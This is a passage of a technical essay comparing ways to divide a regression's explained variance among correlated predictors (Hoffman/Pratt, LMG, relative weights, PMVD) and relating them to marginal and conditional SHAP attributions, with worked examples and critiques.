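If the correlation is zero, $C$ is also zero, $X_1$ explains $\beta_1^2$ in either position, and all the usual measures agree. Bladen and Cutler (2024), in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, simulated six uncorrelated predictors and found almost perfect correlations among coefficients, t-statistics and four measures based on shuffling or removing predictors. They then simulated twelve predictors, four of them correlated at 0.95 with each other. Measures that kept the fitted equation still matched the coefficients, and measures that refitted it matched the t-statistics, but the correlation between the two groups of measures fell to about 0.7.

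Suppose $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=0$ and $\rho=0.8$, which makes the explained variance 1. $X_1$ explains all of it if it enters first and adds 0.36 if it enters second. $X_2$ explains 0.64 if it enters first and adds nothing if it enters second. So 0.64 goes to whichever predictor enters first, and the main proposals disagree about whether $X_2$ should get any of it, given that its coefficient is zero.

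### From Hoffman to Pratt

In a 1960 paper on clinical judgment, Hoffman proposed multiplying each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. These products always add up to R². With variances of 1, the share of $X_1$ in the explained variance is

$$\beta_1(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)=\beta_1^2+\rho\beta_1\beta_2 ,$$

so each predictor keeps its own squared coefficient and gets half of the term that contains the correlation. In the example, $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0.

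Ward criticized the proposal in 1962, and Hoffman replied the same year. Grömping lists Ward among the many authors who rejected it because some shares can be negative. If $\beta_2$ is changed to −0.5 and everything else stays the same, the explained variance falls to 0.45, and Hoffman's formula gives $X_1$ a share of 0.60 and $X_2$ a share of −0.15. Yet $X_2$ has a positive correlation with the outcome, and dropping it would lower the explained variance by 0.09. *Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression* gives a sociological example in which father's education supposedly explains minus 4% of the variance in sons' occupational status.

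The negative share in the example is also odd because $C$ is exactly zero with these numbers. $X_1$ explains 0.36 and $X_2$ explains 0.09 whichever enters first, so the shares are not in dispute even with a correlation of 0.8, yet Hoffman's formula gives different ones.

$C$ can also be negative, because predictors can explain more together than the sum of what they explain alone, as happens with suppressors. In the extreme case that Hamilton (1987) constructed in *Sometimes R² > r²yx₁ + r²yx₂*, two predictors have almost no correlation with the outcome and together explain all of it. *Visualizing Multiple Regression* draws each predictor as an oval inside a rectangle that represents the outcome's variation, with separate ovals for uncorrelated predictors. Such a diagram can't show a negative $C$, because $C$ would be the area where two ovals overlap.

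Darlington reviewed the available measures in 1968 and also rejected Hoffman's. Two of the alternatives were validity, a predictor's plain correlation with the outcome, and usefulness, the R² it adds when it enters last. Neither divides the explained variance among the predictors. In the example with $\beta_2=0$, the squared validities are 1 and 0.64, which add up to more than the total variance. The usefulness values are 0.36 and 0, which leave 0.64 unassigned. According to Coleman, the econometrician Henri Theil rediscovered usefulness in 1971 under the name "incremental contribution".

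In 1987 Pratt revived Hoffman's formula by deriving it from axioms, and it now usually carries Pratt's name. One axiom concerns adding predictors together. Suppose a questionnaire has four items, each with a variance and a coefficient of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The explained variance is 10, and by symmetry each item should get 2.5. If the analyst keeps one item separate and adds the other three into a single score, Pratt requires the shares to be in the ratio 1 to 3, and his formula gives 2.5 and 7.5. Averaging over the two orders of entry would give 3.4 and 6.6, so the separate item's share would rise just because the analyst had combined the others.

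Grömping finds this axiom plausible only for uncorrelated predictors, because the correlation between the two scores should affect how they share credit. Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo (1998), in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression*, defended Pratt's measure against Bring's charge of counterintuitive results. Its supporters treat a negative share as a warning to find the cause before drawing conclusions. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018), in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, answered Grömping by arguing that, of the measures in her review, only Pratt's has a definition of importance grounded in theory. That is a real advantage, but the definition still produces −0.15 in a case where each predictor explains the same positive amount of variance whether it is entered first or second.

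### Averaging over every order

LMG, the average of what a predictor adds over all orders of entry, comes from a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Let $E(S)$ be the variance explained by a regression on the predictors in the set $S$. For $p$ predictors, the LMG share is

$$\text{LMG}(X_j)=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[E(S\cup\{j\})-E(S)\big].$$

The sum covers every set of predictors that leaves out $X_j$, and $|S|$ is the number of predictors in the set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those predictors come before $X_j$. With two predictors and variances of 1, the formula reduces to

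$$\text{LMG}(X_1)=\beta_1^2+\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\tfrac12\rho^2(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2).$$

The first two terms are Hoffman's share. The last term moves credit from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller coefficient. Giving each predictor what it adds when it enters last, plus half of $C$, produces the same result. In the example, $X_1$ gets $0.36+0.32=0.68$ and $X_2$ gets $0+0.32=0.32$.

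William Kruskal drew attention to the idea in 1987, though he mainly suggested a variant whose shares do not add up to R². Other researchers kept arriving at it independently. Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other kinds of regression in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning", and a year later Stufken pointed out that their method was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin reached it from game theory in 2001, using the same Shapley value that SHAP later applied to single predictions. Coleman cites another rediscovery, from 2007. Grömping attributes the repeated rediscoveries to the lack of an accepted standard method, which left each field to invent its own.

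Budescu's dominance analysis, published in 1993, produces the LMG shares and also examines the increments behind them. Luchman (2024), in *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis*, works through a regression of cars' fuel economy on transmission type, number of cylinders and number of carburettors, with an R² of 0.811. Transmission adds the following amounts:

| Predictors already in the equation | R² added by transmission |
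|---|---|
| None | 0.360 |
| Cylinders | 0.033 |
| Carburettors | 0.400 |
| Both | 0.071 |

The two middle figures average 0.216. The average of 0.360, 0.216 and 0.071 is also 0.216, which is transmission's LMG share. Cylinders get 0.417 and carburettors get 0.178. Transmission's share is an average of contributions that vary widely, from almost nothing when it is added after cylinders to more than its solo contribution when it is added after carburettors.

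Budescu therefore distinguished three kinds of dominance, from weakest to strongest. General dominance means that one predictor has a larger LMG share than another. Conditional dominance means that its average increment is larger at every position in the order. Complete dominance means that it adds more than the other to every set of remaining predictors. In the car data, cylinders completely dominate transmission, which completely dominates carburettors, so the ranking doesn't depend on how the increments are averaged. Grömping considers the full set of comparisons too much detail for a crude method and would rather put the effort into a better model. But a ranking that holds for every subset is stronger evidence than the LMG shares alone.

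### Relative weights

LMG needs the explained variance of every subset of predictors. Coleman mentions that marketing models often have 30 predictors, which means more than a billion subsets. The relative-weights method avoids this by replacing the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins. It has five steps:

1. Standardize the outcome and the predictors.
2. Construct uncorrelated variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_p$ that are as close as possible to the original predictors.
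3. Regress the outcome on the $Z$'s. The squared coefficients $c_k^2$ add up to R².
4. Regress each predictor $X_j$ on the $Z$'s, and square the coefficients $\lambda_{jk}$. For each $Z_k$, these squares add up to 1 across the predictors.
5. Give $X_j$ the weight $\sum_k\lambda_{jk}^2c_k^2$.

In the example with $\beta_2=0$, $X_1=0.894Z_1+0.447Z_2$ and $X_2=0.447Z_1+0.894Z_2$. Since $X_1$ accounts for all the explained variance, the outcome's squared coefficients on $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are 0.8 and 0.2. The weight of $X_1$ is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, and that of $X_2$ is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$. These weights equal the LMG shares, as they always do for two predictors.

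This method also took several attempts to develop. In 1962, Gibson tried to settle the argument between Hoffman and Ward by stopping after step 3 and letting each $Z$ stand for its own predictor. That gives 0.8 and 0.2 here, but a $Z$ can represent its predictor poorly when that predictor correlates strongly with others. In 1978, Green, Carroll and DeSarbo regressed the $Z$'s on the $X$'s to relate them back to the predictors. Fabbris objected in 1980 that squared coefficients are a bad guide when the variables on the right-hand side are correlated. Regressing the $X$'s on the $Z$'s avoids that problem, and Fabbris (1980), Genizi (1993) and Johnson (2000) published methods equivalent to the one above. In *Decomposition of R² in Multiple Regression with Correlated Regressors*, Genizi presented the shares only as "descriptive intuitive statistics".

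With more than two predictors, relative weights only approximate LMG. *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* (LeBreton, Ployhart and Ladd, 2004) reports simulations in which relative weights came closest to the rankings from dominance analysis, while standardized coefficients and plain correlations were furthest away. Critics have called the method theoretically flawed and recommended abandoning it. Grömping prefers LMG when it is feasible but finds this criticism too harsh.

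### Feldman's weights and the zero coefficient

Barry Feldman objected to LMG because it gives credit to predictors like $X_2$, which looks important only because it is correlated with a predictor that belongs in the equation. His alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), also averages over orders of entry but gives them unequal weights. The weight of an order $r=(r_1,\dots,r_p)$ is proportional to

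$$L(r)=\prod_{i=1}^{p-1}\frac{1}{E(\text{all})-E(\{r_1,\dots,r_i\})}.$$

Each denominator is the variance left for the remaining predictors to explain after the first $i$ have entered. An order therefore gets a large weight if its early predictors leave little variance for the later ones to explain. In Grömping's example of three uncorrelated predictors with coefficients 4, 1 and 0.3, the order from largest to smallest coefficient gets 86% of the weight, whereas LMG gives each of the six orders 17%.

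With two predictors and variances of 1, the share of $X_1$ becomes

$$\frac{\beta_1^2}{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2}\,\big(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2\big),$$

which divides the whole explained variance in proportion to the losses on removal. In the example, entering $X_1$ first leaves nothing to explain, so that order takes all the weight. $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0.

Feldman (2007) supports the method with a theorem in *A Theory of Attribution*. He treats each order's weight as the probability that the order ranks the predictors correctly by importance. Under a few conditions, such as that relabelling the predictors makes no difference, the only possible weights are equal weights, which give LMG, and the weights above. The choice between them depends on one further axiom, either inclusion or exclusion. The inclusion axiom requires that a predictor that adds explained variance in some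 order also does so in an order with positive weight. The exclusion axiom applies when one predictor would add nothing if entered last and every other predictor would add something. It then puts all the weight on orders in which that predictor comes last. $X_2$ adds 0.64 when it enters first and nothing when it enters last, so its share must be positive under the inclusion axiom and zero under the exclusion axiom.

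Grömping uses simpler versions of the two requirements, based on coefficients, alongside two others. The four criteria are:

- Decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets nothing.
- Inclusion: a predictor with a nonzero coefficient gets something.

The table shows how the measures meet them, with the shares of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in both versions of the example.

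| Measure | $\beta=(1,\,0)$ | $\beta=(1,\,-0.5)$ | Adds up | Never negative | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 1, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.09 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loss on removal | 0.36, 0 | 0.36, 0.09 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hoffman/Pratt | 1, 0 | 0.60, −0.15 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gibson | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.45, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LMG | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.36, 0.09 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
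| Relative weights | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.36, 0.09 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PMVD | 1, 0 | 0.36, 0.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts follow Grömping's 2015 review except in one cell. Grömping says that Gibson's method satisfies inclusion, but in the example with $\beta_2=-0.5$ the method gives $X_2$ a share of zero even though its coefficient is nonzero.

PMVD is the only measure in the table that meets all four criteria, but it behaves less smoothly than LMG when predictors are close to duplicates. If the correlation in the first example is raised to 0.99, LMG gives shares of 0.51 and 0.49. This nearly equal split is reasonable because the data barely distinguish the two predictors. PMVD still gives 1 and 0. If the estimated coefficients were 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the predictions would be nearly the same, but PMVD would give the predictors equal shares. This sensitivity helps explain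 why Grömping found PMVD estimates more variable than LMG estimates for positively correlated predictors. Another drawback is practical, since according to Coleman a US patent covers software that implements PMVD.

### Two causal diagrams

Grömping questions whether exclusion is desirable. The argument is based on the two causal diagrams that imply the same regression, and a simpler version needs only two predictors. Let $Y$ be an exam mark and $X_1$ the pupil's knowledge of the subject. In one diagram, $X_2$ is hours of study, which affect the mark only by increasing knowledge. In the other, $X_2$ is the pupil's confidence, which results from knowledge and has no effect on the mark.

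Study → knowledge → mark

Confidence ← knowledge → mark

Both diagrams can produce coefficients of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8 between the predictors, which makes the regressions identical. But one more unit of study raises the mark by 0.8, while one more unit of confidence doesn't change it. Exclusion gives study and confidence each a share of zero, which is right for confidence but would mislead a school deciding whether to encourage more study.

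An analyst who knew the diagram could enter the predictors in causal order. Study would then get 0.64 and knowledge 0.36 in one diagram, while knowledge would get 1 and confidence 0 in the other. Averaged over the two diagrams, knowledge gets 0.68 and the other predictor gets 0.32, which are exactly the LMG shares. This gives a precise meaning to Grömping's description of LMG as a precaution against not knowing the causal structure. The drawback is that the LMG shares don't match the causal shares in either diagram.

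The case for exclusion is stronger if the only purpose is prediction. Once the regression includes knowledge, adding study or confidence does not improve the forecast. Coleman therefore recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction.

In a neural network, an auditor often knows which diagram applies. A component in an early layer can influence a later component, but not the reverse within a single pass. All of the early component's influence may pass through the later one, in which case a strict exclusion rule would hide it. Two words in a prompt differ because the model computes neither from the other, and their correlation comes from the text that people write. If the model does not use one of the words, changing only that word has no effect on the output. Exclusion is then a sensible requirement for an auditor who wants to know what this particular model uses.

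### Groups and rotated axes

Under another of Pratt's axioms, replacing some predictors with mixtures of one another should not change the group's importance relative to the rest. This is relevant to rotation inside a network, which can change the importance of individual coordinates. Pratt's measure satisfies the axiom. A small example shows that LMG does not, although Coleman credits it with this property.

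Suppose we add to the first example a predictor $W$ that has a variance of 1 and a coefficient of zero and is uncorrelated with everything else. The LMG shares are 0.68 for $X_1$, 0.32 for $X_2$ and zero for $W$. We then rotate $X_1$ and $W$ by 45 degrees, replacing them with $(X_1+W)/\sqrt2$ and $(X_1-W)/\sqrt2$. This changes neither $X_2$ nor the outcome, but the LMG share of $X_2$ falls to 0.29.

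If the analyst knows which predictors might be mixed, a simple remedy is to treat them as one predictor. Coleman describes doing this with related variables, such as several yes/no variables that together encode a single category. If the rotated pair enters and leaves the equation only as a unit, $X_2$ gets 0.32 whatever the rotation. An auditor could likewise group activation coordinates. The group's share would then be well defined, but the question of which coordinate within it mattered most would have no answer.

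### Fertility in Switzerland

Grömping applied the measures to 1888 data from 182 Swiss provinces, with an index of fertility as the outcome. The predictors are the percentages of men in agricultural jobs, draftees with the top mark in an army examination, draftees with more than the minimum education, Catholics, and infants who died before age one. Together they explain 50.2% of the variance. Each row below divides that explained variance into shares that sum to 100%.

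| Measure | Education | Examination | Agriculture | Catholic | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 42.3 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss on removal | 61.9 | 9.6 | 16.2 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Hoffman/Pratt | 59.2 | 25.3 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Gibson | 51.1 | 34.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Relative weights | 47.7 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| LMG | 45.9 | 38.7 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
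| PMVD | 64.0 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

Education ranks first on every measure, but the share assigned to examination results varies. The two predictors explain almost the same amount of variance when used alone. LMG gives them fairly similar shares, while PMVD gives education nearly three times as much as examination. Relying on a single order of entry would be far worse than using any of these averages, because examination gets 72.5% in an order where it enters before education and 2.6% in the reverse order.

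Draftees go to school before they take an army examination, so an analyst might reasonably assume that education influences the results and not the reverse. That would favour entering education first and reduce the need to average over orderings. But it would still be a causal assumption about provinces rather than individuals.

The shares also depended on the form of the regression equation. Adding squared terms for agriculture and Catholicism raised R² by more than ten percentage points and gave those two predictors much larger shares. The decompositions in the table divide only the variance that a straight-line equation explains.

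### The case against any measure

Some statisticians doubt that dividing R² is worthwhile. Ehrenberg's 1990 comment was titled "The Unimportance of Relative Importance", and Stufken and Christensen expressed reservations two years later. Grömping shares part of this scepticism. People often want shares of R² to decide what to change, but an intervention can also alter the correlations among the predictors. If a programme gave every Swiss province the same schooling, education would stop varying, and the shares calculated beforehand would no longer describe the population.

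Stufken hoped that game theory would clarify what the shares mean, but by 2015 Grömping saw no substantial progress and predicted that statisticians would never agree on a unique allocation for correlated predictors. Feldman's theorem narrows the options under certain conditions, but it does not determine whether $X_2$ in the example should receive credit. That depends on whether $X_2$ resembles study or confidence, which the regression cannot show.

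Grömping defends the measures on practical grounds. Researchers should use an agreed causal model if they have one. If they don't, the variables with large shares are natural candidates for anyone trying to influence the outcome. But the measures are too crude to give an in-depth understanding of a subject. Chevan and Sutherland, who had promoted one of these methods, likewise wrote that theoreticians, not statistical techniques, build theory.

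For such rough work, Grömping recommends LMG, or relative weights when there are many predictors, and PMVD for analysts who accept exclusion. Running both LMG and PMVD can be informative, because a large gap between them points to predictors whose importance depends on the unknown causal structure, as with examination in the Swiss data.

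## Shapley attributions when inputs are correlated

SHAP uses the same average over orders of entry as LMG. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introducing SHAP has ten references, and only one, Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), is a study of predictor importance in regression. It cites neither Lindeman, Merenda and Gold nor Kruskal, Budescu or any of the critics of dividing R².

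### From R² to a single prediction

Lipovetsky and Conklin turned to game theory because correlated predictors can make a useful variable appear to contribute negatively to R², which was also the main complaint against Hoffman's formula. The method they arrived at was the same as LMG. Pintér writes in *Regression games* that they did not know the earlier papers by Chevan and Sutherland and by Stufken. SHAP therefore descends from an independent rediscovery of LMG.

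Lipovetsky and Conklin compared values of R², according to both Pintér and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Lundberg and Lee, who call this older method "Shapley regression values", describe it as a comparison of predictions. In their description, an analyst fits one regression with a predictor and another without it, then subtracts the second prediction from the first for the case of interest. Their SHAP paper thus presents the move from R² to a single prediction as if it were already part of the older method.

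The change matters because the Shapley formula averages differences in a value function, so the result depends on which function the analyst supplies. LMG shares are never negative when the model is fitted and evaluated on the same data. Statisticians valued this property, but even a small change to R² can remove it. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, measure R² on new data, where an extra predictor can make predictions worse. In their example with three predictors, the shares are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14.

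### Two ways to fill in an absent input

For a single prediction, the value function has to specify what the model would predict if it knew only some of the inputs. Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown inputs. The two main choices are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones, while marginal SHAP draws them from their overall distribution regardless of the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independent inputs to make it easier to compute, which turns the definition into the marginal version. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, therefore computes something different from their definition whenever inputs are correlated.

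The model $f(x)=x_1$ ignores its second input. Suppose both inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and we want to explain the prediction at $x=(1,1)$. If we know only that $X_2=1$, the expected value of $X_1$ is 0.8.

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. Under the conditional version, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. Similarly, $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.4. Both pairs of attributions add up to the prediction of 1.

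These numbers are closely related to the shares of R² for the same example, which were 0.68 and 0.32 under LMG and 1 and 0 under Hoffman's formula. At a general input, conditional SHAP gives $x_1-0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_2$. Multiply each attribution by the prediction, which has a mean of zero here, and average over the population. The results are

$$E[(X_1-0.4X_2)X_1]=0.68,\qquad E[0.4X_2X_1]=0.32,$$

which are the LMG shares. The same operation on the marginal attributions gives 1 and 0, Hoffman's shares.

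For any linear model with normally distributed inputs, the average product of an input's conditional SHAP attribution and the prediction's deviation from its mean is the input's LMG share. This is because the average product of $E[f\mid X_S]$ and that deviation is the variance that the inputs in $S$ explain, and taking the Shapley average preserves the relationship. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the marginal attribution in a linear model as $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, even with correlated inputs. The average product of this attribution and the deviation is the coefficient times the covariance between predictor and prediction, which is Hoffman's share.

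In linear models, SHAP and the division of R² are closely connected, although Bell and colleagues write that the two "otherwise have little relation". The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP corresponds to the choice between Hoffman's formula and LMG. By assuming independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee returned to Hoffman's formula, whose negative shares Lipovetsky and Conklin were trying to avoid.

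### Should an unused input get credit?

The dispute is about the 0.4 that conditional SHAP gives to $x_2$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes Dummy, a counterpart of the exclusion criterion for machine-learning models. Under Dummy, an input that the model never uses must get zero attribution.

A Shapley value can break this rule, even though Shapley's original axioms include a dummy axiom, because that axiom applies to the value function. $v_{\text{cond}}$ does depend on $x_2$, since learning $x_2$ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has their three desired properties, but their proof takes the value function as given, so it cannot establish which value function to use.

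Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten available inputs. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit such attributions could lead someone to believe that a model uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP with a causal argument. They distinguish a real-world property, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the algorithm. An experimenter can change the number in the income field and leave the other fields alone. The effect depends only on the algorithm, so the experimenter does not need to know what causes what in the world. Setting one field provides no evidence about the others,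 so they should keep their usual distribution. On this view, the independence assumption in SHAP accidentally gave the right quantity, and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from changing the software to estimate conditional expectations more accurately.

Despite that advice, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and looks for better ways to approximate it.

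Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". To test the first claim, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, replacing an input with its average removes exactly its marginal SHAP value from the log odds. The test also changes one input at a time, whereas paying off a debt may change several.

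For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to select one predictor from a correlated group and give the rest coefficients of zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because a gene with a coefficient of zero could still get credit through its correlation with a selected one. This correction was less necessary with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors. Some of the benefit of conditional SHAP therefore came from making up for a model poorly suited to finding genes.

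Credit for unused inputs can also help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it credit even though the model did not use it. A lender might similarly exclude ethnicity from a model but include postcodes that predict it. Marginal SHAP would give ethnicity no credit, while conditional SHAP could reveal the association. Chen and colleagues point out that checking the correlations directly could reveal it too.

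### Copies and causes

Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both marginal and conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Conditional SHAP requires the distribution of the unknown inputs given every possible set of known ones, and its results depend on which variables the analyst lists.

The function $f(x)=x_1$ illustrates the last problem. If we add a third variable that is an exact copy of $x_2$, then $x_1$ comes first in only a third of the orders. It adds 1 in those orders and 0.2 in the rest, so its conditional attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.47, while $x_2$ and its copy get 0.27 each. With enough copies, the conditional attribution of $x_1$ would approach 0.2, even though it is the only input the model uses. Its marginal attribution stays at 1 however many copies we add. Two auditors using conditional attributions could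 therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one of them included a redundant column.

Estimating the conditional expectations is also hard. One method is to average the model's predictions over the people in the dataset who share the known values. If no two people have the same value for any input, the only match is the person whose prediction we want to explain. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every input the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical. Smoothing helps, but the results depend on how much is used. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent inputs with the values of one chosen baseline, which satisfies Dummy but brings back the problem of choosing a zero point.

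*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker form of Dummy, in which an input must get zero attribution only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it. This rule would not force the attribution of $x_2$ to be zero, because the density of $(x_1,x_2)$ depends on $x_2$.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses knowledge of how the inputs affect one another in the world. In the exam example, $x_1$ is knowledge and the model predicts the mark from knowledge alone. If $x_2$ is hours of study, setting it to 1 raises expected knowledge to 0.8, and the attributions are 0.6 and 0.4, as in conditional SHAP. If $x_2$ is confidence, which results from knowledge, setting it leaves expected knowledge unchanged, and the attributions are 1 and 0, as in marginal SHAP. So the same causal question determines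 whether exclusion is reasonable in regression and which version of SHAP correctly describes the effect of changing something in the world.

An auditor usually wants to know only what this model did with this input. Suppose a language model refuses a request because it contains the word "explosive", and the word "quarry" often appears in the same prompts. Conditional SHAP could give "quarry" part of the credit even if deleting it would never change the answer. Marginal SHAP would give it none. The argument of Janzing and colleagues applies directly here because the auditor can edit the prompt.

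### Suppressors

An attribution method can satisfy Dummy and still give a large attribution to an input that carries no information about the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a voice $s$ plus a hum $d$, and a second records only the hum. The inputs are $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, and the outcome is the voice, $y=s$. The voice and the hum are independent, each with variance 1.

The second microphone's signal, $x_2$, is uncorrelated with the voice, $y$. But subtracting it from the first microphone's signal, $x_1$, recovers the voice perfectly, so the regression is $y=x_1-x_2$ with an R² of 1. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor. The first microphone explains 0.5 of the variance if it enters first and adds 1 if it enters second, while the second explains nothing if it enters first and adds 0.5 if it enters second. Averaging over the two orders gives LMG shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which agrees with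 Grömping's formula for two predictors.

| Measure | $x_1$ (voice and hum) | $x_2$ (hum only) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.50 | 0 |
| Loss on removal | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| LMG | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PMVD | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Hoffman/Pratt | 1.00 | 0 |

Feldman designed PMVD to give irrelevant predictors a share of zero, but it gives the suppressor $x_2$ a larger share than LMG does. The exclusion criterion requires a zero share only for predictors whose coefficient is zero. The coefficient of $x_2$ is −1, so the inclusion criterion requires its share to be nonzero. Hoffman's formula gives $x_2$ a share of zero because it multiplies the coefficient by the predictor's correlation with the response, which is zero in this example.

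Both versions of SHAP also give the suppressor a nonzero attribution. When $s=1$ and $d=3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the prediction is 1. Marginal SHAP attributes 4 to the first input and −3 to the suppressor, while conditional SHAP attributes 1.5 and −0.5.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) used an example of this kind in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn researchers who train models to predict mental states from brain recordings. A large weight on a recording site does not show that the site carries information about the mental state, because the model may be using the site to cancel noise. They proposed converting the weights into a pattern that shows how each input varies with the model's output. For the microphones, the pattern is each input's covariance with the output divided by the output's variance, which gives 1 and 0.

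In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to newer attribution methods. They derived formulas for many of these methods for a two-input classification problem in which one input was a suppressor. Most of the methods gave the suppressor nonzero importance when the noise in the two inputs was correlated.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. A high score for a suppressor would mislead a neuroscientist looking for the part of the brain that represents a mental state. But the model uses the second microphone, and replacing its signal with silence would let the hum through, so an auditor who wants to know what the model depends on should want $x_2$ to have a nonzero score. To avoid wrongly concluding that $x_2$ contains evidence about the voice, the auditor can report each input's attribution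 alongside its correlation with the outcome.

Conversely, predictors that correlate strongly with the outcome can receive low importance. Hours of study in the exam example are a simple case. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, found this in simulated data with nine variables, using linear coefficients, random forests and the Shapley values of neural networks. To find variables worth studying, Vowels recommends measuring each variable's association with the outcome separately.

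### Verdinelli and Wasserman's four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated predictors. They consider the model

$$Y=\beta X_1+\gamma X_2+\dots+\gamma X_d+\varepsilon$$

and ask how important $X_1$ is when each predictor has a variance of 1. The predictors are either independent or all identical. The Shapley value here divides explained variance, as LMG does.

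| Case | Coefficients | Predictors | Loss on removing $X_1$ | Shapley share of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta\neq0,\ \gamma=0$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | $\beta\neq0,\ \gamma=0$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | $\beta=0,\ \gamma\neq0$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $\beta=0,\ \gamma\neq0$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

In case 2, $X_1$ is the only predictor in the formula, yet its Shapley share approaches zero as the number of copies grows. In case 4, $X_1$ can have a large share even though it is not in the formula.

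The preprint gives the share of $X_1$ in case 4 as $\gamma^2d^2$, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total explained variance. When all the predictors are identical, the regression function is $\gamma(d-1)X_1$ and the explained variance is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. Whichever predictor enters first explains all of it, and each enters first in $1/d$ of the orders, so the share of $X_1$ is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. The general formula earlier in the preprint gives the same value. With ten predictors and $\gamma=1$, the correct share is 8.1 out of 81, whereas the printed formula gives 100. The correction does not affect the argument, because $X_1$ still gets as much credit as the predictors with nonzero coefficients.

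Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether axioms about players in a game suit statistical models. The axioms apply to every subset of predictors, including many that predict badly and nobody would use. They also require the shares to add up, although importance need not be additive. The resulting number is hard to interpret as well. A loss on removal of 7.2 means squared error rises by 7.2 when the predictor is removed, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such simple meaning.

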